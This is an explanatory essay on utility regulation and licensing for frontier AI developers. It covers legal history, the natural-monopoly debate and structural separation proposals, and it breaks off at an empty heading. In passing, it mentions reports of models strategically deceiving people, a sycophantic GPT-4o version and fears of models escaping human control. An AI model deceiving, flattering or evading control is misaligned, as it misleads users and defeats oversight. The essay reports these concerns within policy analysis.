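# Public-utility regulation and licensing for a concentrated frontier AI market

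## What are utility regulation and licensing, and why propose them for AI companies?

Public-utility regulation is a set of ongoing rules on what a firm may charge, whom it must serve, how good its service must be and which other businesses it may enter. Governments apply it to firms that provide an essential service with little competition, such as the company that owns a city's electric wires. A license is permission that a firm must get from the government before it begins an activity. The government can attach conditions to it, and can suspend or withdraw it. Scholars, journalists and some company executives now propose utility regulation or licensing for the makers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

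Utility regulation addresses market power, while licensing addresses danger. A firm has market power when its customers have no alternative, so it can overcharge them or favor some over others. A market can have either problem without the other, and a good deal of confusion in the AI debate comes from using evidence for one regime to argue for the other.

### The utility bargain

Utility regulation centers on an exchange between a firm and the state. NARUC's *History of Utility Regulation and Regulatory Agencies*, training material from the association of US state utility regulators, gives the usual terms. The firm must serve everyone who applies, on equal terms, safely and adequately, at a just and reasonable price. In return, it may charge enough to cover its costs and attract new capital. It also gets protection from competitors and the power to take private land for its lines, with compensation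 to the owner. Hempling's *Regulating Public Utility Performance* also lists a limit on the firm's liability for negligence as part of the traditional package, which would matter a great deal if the regulated product could do serious harm.

Utility regulation benefits both customers and the company. In the early electricity business, the cost of each kilowatt-hour fell as a company produced more, so one company could supply a city more cheaply than several could. Economists call this a natural monopoly. Without regulation, that company could keep the savings. Under regulation, customers share them, and the company can borrow at low interest because investors no longer fear that a rival will string a second set of wires.

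"Bargain" is a contested figure of speech, though. Peskoe (2016), in *Utility Regulation Should not Be Characterized as a "Regulatory Compact"*, searched legal databases and found no court decision or commission order that used the phrase "regulatory compact" before 1982, when state utility laws were already 75 years old. Peskoe argues that regulation rests on statutes, which legislatures can rewrite, and that utilities adopted the language of a compact when they wanted customers to pay for failed investments or wanted to keep competitors out. The 1982 case shows that a utility gets a fair chance at a return but no guarantee of one. Boston Edison had cancelled a nuclear plant and asked its customers to cover the cost. Massachusetts regulators allowed only part of it, because they thought a prudent company would have given up the project in June 1980.

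### From grain elevators to the power grid

The legal idea behind utility regulation appears in the work of the English judge Matthew Hale. He wrote around 1670 that the owner of a port's only wharf could not charge whatever he liked, because the wharf had become "affected with a public interest". The U.S. Supreme Court relied on that phrase in *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), a case about Chicago's grain elevators, which were huge warehouses between the railway tracks and the harbor. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through them on its way to the Atlantic coast. Nine firms controlled all fourteen elevators. Every year they agreed on their storage charges and published them in the newspapers in January. In 1871 the Illinois legislature set a maximum charge that gave customers thirty days of storage for the price the firms had asked for twenty. One firm, Munn and Scott, ignored the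 law, paid a fine and appealed. The Court sided with the state because the elevators together amounted to a "virtual" monopoly over a trade on which the public depended.

Justice Field dissented, arguing that if a legislature may set prices wherever a business affects the community, it may also set house rents and the prices of cloth and books, since the public has an interest in all of those. His objection has persisted, and the Court never settled on a test that would answer it. Macey and Richardson (2025) quote the teaching notes of Felix Frankfurter, later a justice, who thought the whole field came down to which businesses belong in it and how much control over them is wise.

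Railroads came next, and became the first industry under federal regulation when Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in 1887, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*. The act required "reasonable and just" rates and created a five-member commission to hear complaints and obtain documents. It also banned rebates to favored shippers, rate discrimination and pooling, in which rival railroads share traffic or revenue, according to the reference entry *Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*. Interstate telephone service came under a separate regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, in 1934.

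Cities at first gave an electricity franchise to almost any company that asked, and the companies all strung wires through the same rich downtown districts. Many then failed or merged. The surviving companies asked for state regulation, which is the part of this history most relevant to AI. Samuel Insull, the most powerful utility executive of the period, told an audience in 1913 that regulation had one great advantage, "and that advantage is protection". Wisconsin and New York had begun regulating electric rates under state law in 1907, and by 1922, in Peskoe's count, 37 states had commissions overseeing electric utilities.

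*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a law professor's primer from October of that year, compares what grain elevators, railroads and power companies have in common to a family resemblance, in which no set of features is required of every member. Such businesses tend to be inputs to many other activities, and they tend to sell services, which customers cannot resell as they can goods. Something also usually weakens competition among them, such as natural monopoly, a network that grows more valuable with each user, high costs of switching supplier, or a need for firms to connect with one another, as postal services do across borders.

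AI models fit the first two features fairly well. Other businesses build on them, and the leading companies sell access as a service, though an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, looks more like a good. The third feature is harder to judge because it depends on how much competition the model makers face. An older definition from the economist James Bonbright, whom NARUC cites, would exclude AI because it tied the word "utility" to a permanent physical connection between the supplier's plant and the customer's premises.

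Sitaraman also sorts lawmakers' goals into three groups. The industrial policy goals included building a reliable, integrated system across a whole territory and preventing ruinous competition. The fair-dealing goals were to prevent monopoly prices, shoddy service, and favoritism between similar customers. The social goals included universal access and keeping private wealth from overwhelming democracy. Regulated firms often gained from this regulation too, so people disagree about whether the field is a check on monopoly or regulatory capture, meaning control of the regulator by the firms it regulates. The goals do not include protecting the public from a catastrophically dangerous product.

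### Licensing, and the two grounds

Governments more often require a license for that kind of danger. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian uses of radioactive material to protect health, safety and national security, and a company needs its permission before running a reactor. The timing matters because a regulator who finds that a utility overcharged its customers can order lower prices the next year, but no later order can undo a meltdown.

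A nuclear plant can also be regulated on both grounds by separate agencies. The federal commission decides whether the reactor is safe to run, and a state utility commission decides what customers pay for it, which was the only issue in the Boston Edison dispute. The separation is not perfect, because utilities must also meet strict safety standards for hazards such as sagging wires and ruptured pipes, as the Regulatory Assistance Project explains in its beginner's guide, *Electricity Regulation in the US* (2016). But other agencies generally handle a utility's effects on air, water and land.

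A licensing requirement also doesn't show which ground a law rests on. The Illinois act of 1871 required the owner of every large Chicago grain elevator to hold a license and post a $10,000 bond, and a court could revoke the license of an owner who broke the rules. The license was meant to enforce the price ceiling and the other storage rules, not to protect people from dangerous elevators.

| Market power? | Danger? | Familiar case | What the case calls for |
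|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Chicago's grain elevators in the 1870s | Utility regulation |
| No | Yes | Radioactive materials in hospitals, universities and factories | Licensing |
| Yes | Yes | A nuclear reactor owned by a monopoly electric company | Both, each with its own test |
| No | No | A tailor's or shoemaker's shop, two of Field's examples | Neither; ordinary contract, consumer and antitrust law |

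In AI, the problems that utility regulation and licensing address can occur separately. If one company sold the only capable model and the model could do no serious harm, customers would need protection on price and access, but a safety license would add nothing. If fifty companies sold equally capable models, any of which could help a novice make a biological weapon, prices would be low and customers would have plenty of choice. The case for a license would still be as strong as if one company sold such a model, and probably stronger, because there would be fifty firms to watch. Choosing the wrong regime can also do harm. A price ceiling on a dangerous model makes misuse cheaper, while a license for a harmless one mostly keeps out new competitors, which can create the market power that utility regulation then has to restrain.

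### The AI stack

"AI companies" covers several industries, and market power differs among them. They are usually divided into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman, 2025) describes the competition in each. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the photolithography machines needed for advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates chip manufacturing, and Nvidia dominates chip design. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud computing. The model layer was more competitive, led by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, with others such as the French firm Mistral behind them. The application layer was also competitive. Some companies operate in several layers (Google is in at least three), so a cloud provider can favor its own models over those of a rival that rents its computers. Electricity is a precedent for regulating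 layers differently. In much of the United States, regulators opened power generation to competition but kept regulating the wires.

### Who proposes this, and what they mean

The best-known use of the word "utility" for AI comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He was speaking at a BlackRock infrastructure summit in Washington on 11 March 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). According to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he predicted that every model maker's business would come down to selling tokens, the small units of text that models read and produce. Intelligence would then be "a utility like electricity or water", which people buy from OpenAI "on a meter".

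This describes a way of selling. Altman proposed no regulated price, duty to serve or ceiling on profit. He was worried about a shortage of computing power, which would either push prices up until only the rich could pay or lead society to ration computing by central planning. Altman thinks such planning almost always goes badly and prefers to "flood the market". Later in the same conversation, he said that society should set the rules for AI through the democratic process, but he did not connect this to utility law. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* links the utility comparison to an earlier remark, that the government would end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", and takes the comparison as a tacit request for subsidy. OpenAI's executives had already backed away from the earlier remark, so the link is Gizmodo's inference. The warning is still fair, because a company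 could well want the protections of the utility bargain without the obligations.

Antimonopoly scholars use "utility regulation" to mean the legal tradition itself. Sitaraman wants to borrow tools from it, including rules that bar a firm in one layer of the AI stack from owning businesses in another and rules that require firms to treat customers equally. The grievance behind the equal-treatment idea is that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI was in talks to buy it. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* summarizes a report by the researchers Ramzanali and Rajan that uses the episode as its case study. The episode shows that a model maker can shut out a business customer when a rival may buy it, but not that Windsurf had no other supplier, which would be needed to support a claim of market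 power.

Others in the same circle want broader reform. A March 2026 white paper listed in the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes utility-style regulation among measures for Congress to consider if AI investment crashes. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency. They argue that Congress never regulated the markets AI now depends on, including cloud computing, search and app stores, so quick fixes for frontier models will rest on a weak foundation.

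Writers on the left tend to mix the case for utility regulation with the case for licensing. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a July 2025 essay in the socialist magazine Jacobin, asks for utility regulation and a public jobs program for displaced workers, and compares AI models to electric infrastructure. But it opens with evidence of danger, citing OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and reports of models strategically deceiving people. That evidence alone supports licensing, so the argument for utility rules would have to rest on the infrastructure comparison. Other writers on the left distrust the danger argument itself. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are burning through money. Wimbish and Dayen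 would rather the government use existing laws.

Bryson's 2026 blog post, *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?*, uses "utility" even more broadly, for companies whose reach crosses borders. Bryson wants treaties under which governments regulate such companies together and share the tax revenue from them. The argument concerns concentrated wealth and power, so it belongs with the market-power arguments, though a state commission setting rates would do little to address that concern.

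Safety advocates worry about dangerous models, and they like licensing because it lets officials refuse a model before anyone releases or even builds it. Some of the companies now ask for limits on similar grounds. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of the news site Axios, who wrote on 2 December that Anthropic and OpenAI were "begging" for limits because their creations might otherwise escape human control. Political Wire also raises the suspicion that the companies may want regulation to lock in their position and block newcomers. Insull's career makes that suspicion reasonable, since he wanted protection from rivals. But duplicate wires really were wasteful then, and the AI companies could likewise have a selfish motive while warning of a real danger.

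## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Duplicate power lines were wasteful because electricity supply was a natural monopoly. If frontier AI is one too, competition among its developers wastes money in the same way and may well leave only one company, and the economic case for utility regulation would be strong. Scholars have disagreed about this since 2022. Frontier AI probably meets the strict definition of a natural monopoly, but so does nearly all software, and in late 2026 no company looks close to taking the whole market. The disagreement is largely about whether a model six months or a year behind the newest one is a good enough substitute for it.

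### The cost test

Economists define natural monopoly by a property of costs called subadditivity. Write C(Q) for what it costs one firm to produce a quantity Q, and suppose that two firms divide the same quantity into Q1 and Q2, so that Q1 + Q2 = Q. Costs are subadditive if, however the firms divide it,

C(Q) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

In the simplest version of C for an AI model, training costs a fixed amount F and each query costs a constant amount c. One firm answering Q queries spends F + cQ. Two firms splitting the same queries spend 2F + cQ, because each trains its own model. The single firm is cheaper by F at any market size, so if running costs are constant, any fixed cost is enough to pass the test. The duplication matters less in a bigger market, because F is a smaller share of the total cost.

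*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses the example of a factory that can make every ping-pong ball the world wants. If a second firm builds another such factory, the two undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of making one more ball, and neither recovers what it spent on the building, so a sensible second firm stays out. But once the first factory is running at full capacity, a newcomer may be able to build the next one more cheaply than the incumbent can, and the monopoly disappears. Airlines and power plants also have high fixed costs and low running costs, and competition proved possible in both industries.

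### Why scholars expected one firm to win

Months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, especially where development and computing costs are high and network effects are strong. A product has network effects when it gets better for everyone as more people use it. Training takes a great deal of computing and each later query takes little, so the average cost of a query falls as queries accumulate. The first application in a market also collects fresh data from real customers before any rival can, which helps it improve and attract more customers.

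In passages that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania concedes that software's fixed costs are small next to those of a power plant and a grid, so competing software firms waste less than competing utilities would. He also allows that two song recommenders could share a market if one matched genres and the other matched lyrics.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, applied the argument to the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. They found economies of scale, for the reason Narechania gave, and some economies of scope, meaning that one company can supply models for many uses more cheaply than separate companies can. A single model can copyedit, plan a holiday and check computer code. Being first also helped, though a company had to keep spending on its product and marketing to hold the advantage. Talent, data and computing power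 were scarce. The winning company could eventually have a role in nearly every transaction in the economy.

Vipra and Korinek were partly responding to a memo leaked in May 2023, in which a senior Google engineer claimed that no significant barrier protected Google or OpenAI from newcomers. They thought the engineer was wrong about the most capable models, whose market they believed tended toward natural monopoly and might need utility-style rules. They also expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, a point that later summaries of their view often omit.

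RAND, a research institute, examined the question more formally in 2024. According to Coggle's online outline of the report, *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, RAND started with subadditivity, economies of scale and economies of scope as general criteria. It then described how companies produce a foundation model, adapted the criteria to that process, and applied them to the market at the time. Its definition of natural monopoly assumed a homogeneous good, meaning that buyers don't care which company's version they get.

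NTIA's *Competition Innovation Research*, a US government report, warned that model markets could move toward monopoly or oligopoly because models, like television shows and books, cost a lot to make and little to copy. The comparison is an odd one for this purpose, because readers want different books and so no single company publishes them all.

### Then the rivals arrived

In September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead over every other model. Fourteen months later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) counted 16 labs whose models beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where people compare pairs of answers from different models. They called the competition fierce. OpenAI's top model had about a 55 percent chance of beating Google's, which ranked second, and about a 58 percent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three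 within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months.

Many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs. Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut one another until price equals the cost of one more unit. Such low prices benefit customers, but they are weak evidence against natural monopoly, because rival firms in a natural monopoly also undercut one another shortly before one of them closes. Spending was also more concentrated than capability. At the end of 2023, OpenAI took 39 percent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30 percent.

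Korinek and Vipra still worried about a shakeout like the one among digital platforms in the 2000s, when fierce early competition left a few survivors earning monopoly profits. According to a summary of their paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, but the market is also growing, which makes room for more. The outcome depends on whether training costs or the market grows faster.

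### Cheap followers

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, think the natural-monopoly argument relies on too narrow a definition of the market. They would include followers, companies such as DeepSeek and Meta whose open-weight models would have been the best in the world if they had come out six months earlier. This delay is the follower lag, the time between when a capability appears in a frontier model and when it appears in a cheap or open-weight one.

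They give two reasons why it stays cheap to follow the leader. First, better training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. The research group Epoch AI estimated that this cost halves about every eight months. Second, ability rises slowly with computing power, following a power law, so doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. A company can therefore spend far less than the leader and end up only a little behind.

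DeepSeek is their main example. OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a clearly better model, V3, for just over $5 million. If the cost had halved every eight months, it would still have been about $16 million by then, so DeepSeek beat the trend. Critics objected that the $5 million left out the research that made training so cheap. Goldstein and Salib accept this, but answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out such costs too, and that anyone can now repeat the result for about $5 million.

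Goldstein and Salib also argue that training costs are small next to the market. They use a speculative figure of $1 billion for training GPT-5 and about $5 billion for answering users' queries, against more than $10 billion in revenue. At these costs, one firm serving the whole market would spend $6 billion. Two firms that split the customers evenly would each spend $1 billion on training and $2.5 billion on answering queries, or $7 billion together. Costs are therefore subadditive, which makes the example a natural monopoly by Goldstein and Salib's own definition.

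Their case really rests on the waste being small and short-lived. If a second firm waits before it trains a model of the same ability, the extra cost shrinks:

| Who supplies the market | Training | Running | Total | Extra cost over one firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | $1 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | none |
| Two firms, training at the same time | $2 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion | 17% |
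| Two firms, the second 8 months later | $1.5 billion | $5 billion | $6.5 billion | 8% |
| Two firms, the second 24 months later | $1.125 billion | $5 billion | $6.125 billion | 2% |
| Four firms, training at the same time | $4 billion | $5 billion | $9 billion | 50% |

Goldstein and Salib compare this to a 19th century in which the cost of laying railroad track halved every eight months. Building a second railroad would still have been wasteful in some sense, but after a few years the waste would have been trivial, and even slightly better service would have justified it. Their revenue figure also suggests that several firms could survive. Ten billion dollars of revenue leaves $5 billion after running costs, enough to pay for five such training runs, provided competition doesn't push prices down in the meantime.

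The $1 billion figure is probably too low, though. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training cost usually count only the final run, not the trial runs before it. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses mainly to heavy investment in research, development and growth, but research is also a fixed cost, and each rival has to repeat much of it. If the true fixed cost were $5 billion, one firm would spend $10 billion and two would spend $15 billion, and that 50 percent waste would be much harder to dismiss.

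Goldstein and Salib cite another Epoch AI estimate in a footnote, that the cost of the largest training runs is doubling every eight months. Although matching last year's best model gets cheaper, every company that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay more for each new generation. The waste in the table shrinks only for companies that are content to stay behind the frontier.

A better defense of competition than the small size of the waste is that rival labs make different things, while the cost test compares one firm with two firms making the same thing. Leading researchers disagree about which methods will work, so several companies funding different approaches at great expense will probably find the good ones sooner than a single company would. If that speeds up progress much, paying for training twice is worth the money. Goldstein and Salib oppose utility-style control of prices and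 quality for the same reason. The argument is persuasive for now, but it justifies tolerating duplicated costs in a natural monopoly without showing that there is no duplication.

Vipra and Korinek disagree with Goldstein and Salib less than their papers' titles suggest. Vipra and Korinek saw a tendency to natural monopoly among the most capable models and intense competition among the models behind them. Goldstein and Salib also see a few firms at the frontier, with many others just behind, but they count them all as part of the same market. Which view is right depends on the customer. A shop that sorts its email with AI can use last year's model, but a bank looking for flaws in its own software needs a model at least as good as the one its attackers have.

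Someone also has to pay for the free models that trail the frontier. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising, and that it chose to because its first Llama was too far behind the frontier to compete any other way. A company in that position might stop if its models caught up or if it lost interest in competing.

### User data and product differences

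Narechania's data argument now holds up less well than his cost argument. It applied when companies improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. Goldstein and Salib point out that much of the progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning. A model attempts hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right answers. This method requires good problems and virtual environments to practice in, which are scarce. Engineers build them, so a large user base does little to help a company.

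Too much user data can even do harm. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that training heavily on users' preferences makes a model worse. They admit that user data could matter again if models learn physical trades by guiding people through real jobs, as an AI electrician might. A law review article, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), also concludes that fears of monopoly through control of data are overstated.

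Data other than users' chats could still be a barrier. Korinek and Vipra report that 79 percent of US news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text, which favors companies that own large archives or can afford to license them. Synthetic data, which models generate, replaces some of this text, but generating it takes computing power, so the barrier becomes partly a matter of access to chips rather than data.

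Product differences do more to keep several companies in the market. Some people find Claude's manner less frustrating than ChatGPT's, or prefer one model for code and another for mathematics, and many could happily pay for both. If so, no single model can serve the whole market well, even if supplying only one would cost least. But the more customers care about these differences, the less a cheap follower restrains what the leaders can charge, which weakens the argument about followers. Both arguments can hold for different customers, but neither is then enough on its own to show that the leaders lack market power.

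### What the 2026 figures add

The best recent evidence on prices and entry comes from the OECD's June 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly by half each year. Over the same period, the number of companies developing such models rose from 9 to 47, and the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

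Falling prices alone don't rule out natural monopoly, since electricity also got cheaper as power companies grew. Entry is stronger evidence against it, because a market heading for a single supplier shouldn't gain 38 developers in 27 months. The OECD also finds that the number of developers on what it calls the economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years, with most staying there for only a few months. However, that frontier is the best performance available at each price, so a company can reach it with a cheap, middling model, and the count doesn't show that eight developers can build the most capable model in the world.

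The price index tracks the price of a token, but customers pay for finished work. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so the OECD warns that the effective cost of using AI could rise even as tokens get cheaper. The OECD still calls the market highly oligopolistic and expects the structural risks to competition to intensify.

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is more than the roughly $13 billion that Goldstein and Salib expected OpenAI to earn in all of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months was 13 times that of a year earlier. Customers paid this much while free open-weight models were available, which suggests that they don't consider a follower's model good enough for a lot of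 valuable work. But some of the money pays for convenience, since a free model still needs computers and staff to run it.

A monopolist with a secure position would be making money, but Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter as its growth slowed (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its far larger net loss of $104 billion over nine months is weak evidence about competition, because $94 billion of it was an accounting adjustment linked to financing agreements. The operating loss has two possible explanations. Rivals may be holding prices down permanently, or several companies may be spending heavily to become the only one that survives.

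Anthropic's filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments to spend on computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70 billion is due in the next 12 months, which is more than the company's revenue of $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments. Few newcomers could raise money on that scale. But the $895.4 billion is not the right value for F in the cost test, because it includes data centers that serve customers as well as train models. The cost of serving grows with the number of customers, whichever company they choose. Only the spending that each rival must repeat counts as duplication, and we can't tell from the total how large that is.

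Scarce computing power complicates the test further. In *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, Küsters and Kullas (2026) judged in January that computing was still the most significant bottleneck, despite the spread of efficient open models. Because the whole industry is short of chips, small rivals can't count on gaining the customers whom the leader can't serve. A second lab's training run also uses chips that could have been used to answer customers' queries, so duplication is more wasteful for society during a shortage. Chip makers and cloud companies gain the most bargaining power from the shortage. In 2023, according to figures the OECD cites, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for AI's main type of chip, and three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. Those figures suggest that market power is easier to find among these suppliers than among the model makers.

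The follower lag is the weakest number in the debate. Goldstein and Salib's six-month figure comes from a magazine article of November 2024, which predates both DeepSeek's V3 and most of the progress in reinforcement learning. Even if the figure still holds, a follower six months behind pays about 60 percent of the leader's training cost to match its model exactly, because the cost of reaching a given capability halves every eight months. To save more, the follower has to accept a slightly worse model.

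### A stricter test

Subadditivity lets in too much. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, makes this complaint about software in general. Writing code costs a lot and copying it costs almost nothing, so nearly every program passes, including video games, which compete ferociously. McNish would regulate something as a natural monopoly only if it meets all five of these conditions:

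1. Its economies of scale never run out. Either average cost keeps falling, or there are network effects that customers can't escape by connecting rival services or using several at once.
2. Competing versions of it differ little.
3. Regulators can separate it from the competitive parts of the business without losing much.
4. It has looked like a natural monopoly for long enough that innovation seems unlikely to undo it.
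5. Regulation would serve a compelling social purpose, and slightly lower prices are rarely enough.

The conditions apply to individual assets or services, and a company may own some that meet them and some that don't. McNish's main example is web search. Search itself is probably not a natural monopoly, because search engines can differ in how they rank and present results. The underlying index of web pages is a stronger candidate, because little would be gained if every search company built its own. Google's index covers about 45 billion pages and Microsoft's about 7 billion.

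McNish doesn't apply the test to AI models, but it can be applied to them. Training costs give them large economies of scale. Network effects are weak, and people can easily use two chatbots. Separation looks possible, since the labs already sell access to their models apart from their chatbots. Whether regulation would have a compelling purpose depends on how essential the models become. The models most clearly fail the test on time, because no company has held the lead for long. McNish would have regulators watch an industry for some years before acting, partly because earlier fears about companies such as Microsoft and Uber faded as their markets changed.

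Goldstein and Salib treat the rapid commoditization of models, in which they become close substitutes sold near the cost of running them, as the opposite of natural monopoly. Under McNish's test, however, close substitutes make natural monopoly more likely. Electricity, for example, is a nearly uniform product, and the wires that carry it are still a monopoly. Whether a market with uniform products is a natural monopoly also depends on what each new supplier has to spend. A new AI company avoids almost the whole cost of training if it can download a free model instead of training its own.

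### If AI research helps the leaders pull away

The follower argument assumes that the lag stays short, but AI systems that speed up AI research could lengthen it. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra considered an "intelligence feedback loop" in which a lab with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones, and its lead compounds until it has a large monopoly.

There is now some evidence for the first part of this loop. The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR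 tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to AI assistance. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

A follower falls further behind if only the leader speeds up. Suppose a follower is six months behind a leader progressing at the same pace, and the leader then doubles its pace. A year later, the follower will need another 18 months to match the leader's newest model. If the leader's pace is only 1.4 times the old one, which is METR's estimate when it includes models from all developers, the lag grows to about 11 months. But if both companies double their pace, the lag shrinks to three months, because the follower covers the same gap in half the time.

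A long lag would create market power without much duplicate spending, although Goldstein and Salib treat the two as going together. With training costs halving every eight months, a follower 18 months behind would pay only about a fifth of the leader's training cost, so its duplicate spending would be small and the cost test would look more reassuring. But market power would be a real problem for those 18 months, because customers who needed the best model would have a single supplier that could charge high prices.

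METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the assessment doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals, which may have sped up just as much. Followers can rent the leaders' released models to help with their own research, and some have trained their own models on the outputs. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca, an early open model trained on the outputs of a closed one.

That help depends on what the leaders choose to sell. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models among the risks to competition. A lab that keeps its best model for its own researchers gives followers nothing to rent or copy, though it also gives up the revenue. Keeping methods secret also denies followers help. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and described the aim as removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Evidently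 it thinks its rivals could catch up faster with that information.

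## What would regulating AI companies as utilities involve?

Legislatures have several ways to control a company whose customers can't go elsewhere, and some demand far more of the regulator than others. Sitaraman stresses that utility regulation has never taken a single form. A government can forbid the company to own certain other businesses, require it to treat customers alike or to make its systems work with those of rivals, or set its prices. It can also become a supplier itself. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman 2024) makes the fullest case for using these tools on AI, and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, has since published plans for particular layers of the AI stack. These writers push least for price control, although it is what most people associate with the word "utility".

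### Keeping the layers apart

Structural separation bars a firm in one layer of an industry from owning businesses in another. The standard example is the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railroads from hauling the goods, except timber, of any company in which they had a stake. A railroad that owned coal mines could give its own coal the best cars and the lowest rates, and barring it from carrying that coal removed its reason to favor one mine over another.

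Narechania and Sitaraman would let Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computing power but not own the models and applications that run on it. This would prevent a kind of favoritism that has already happened. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites a Federal Trade Commission investigation which found that a large cloud company had pushed a startup down the queue for leading chips to serve a model developer it had partnered with. Separation is also easy to enforce, because regulators only have to check whether a company owns a forbidden business, not monitor how it treats each customer. Narechania and Sitaraman wouldn't separate chips from cloud computing for now, since combining them may have real benefits.

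The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *After the AI Crash* (2026) goes further, proposing to bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning data centers, chip businesses or the energy systems that supply them. Alphabet would have to sell Google Cloud and its chip division. Microsoft would spin off its cloud business, and Amazon would separate its cloud business from its retail business. Nvidia would give up its dozens of stakes in AI companies, and OpenAI would leave data-center joint ventures such as Stargate. Labs could still rent computing power from any provider.

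The main motive for the plan is financial stability. Chip and cloud companies invest in AI labs, which spend the money on chips and cloud computing, so speculation in one layer inflates demand in another. The plan is nicknamed a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated commercial banks from investment banks. Its ban is worded too broadly, because it would also cover the many banks and carmakers that run their own data centers and write software with AI in it.

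The plan's main precedent from computing supports a milder remedy than separation. In 1969, under pressure from antitrust suits, IBM stopped bundling its software with its machines, and a separate software industry grew up. But IBM remained one company. The Justice Department had argued for a full separation, but dropped the case after 13 years. Separation can also deprive the market of a competitor. Google designs its own AI chips, which Goldstein and Salib count as new competition for Nvidia. If separated now, Google's chip division would survive as an independent company and might sell more widely, but an earlier separation rule could have kept Google from designing chips at all.

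Other plans from the same circle rely less on separation. Ramzanali (2025), in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, treats the cloud as the most pressing layer but lists separation last, for use "if necessary". *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a September 2025 blueprint that the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator summarizes on its website, combines separation with neutrality and interoperability rules and with treating the cloud as critical infrastructure. *After the AI Crash* adds a duty for cloud companies to know who their customers are. That duty helps against misuse, so it belongs with the danger arguments and would make sense even if there were many cloud companies.

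Even the sweeping version would let one company build both models and applications, because so many new products, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, come from companies that do both. It would therefore not have helped Windsurf, the coding company that lost its access to Claude.

### Treating customers alike

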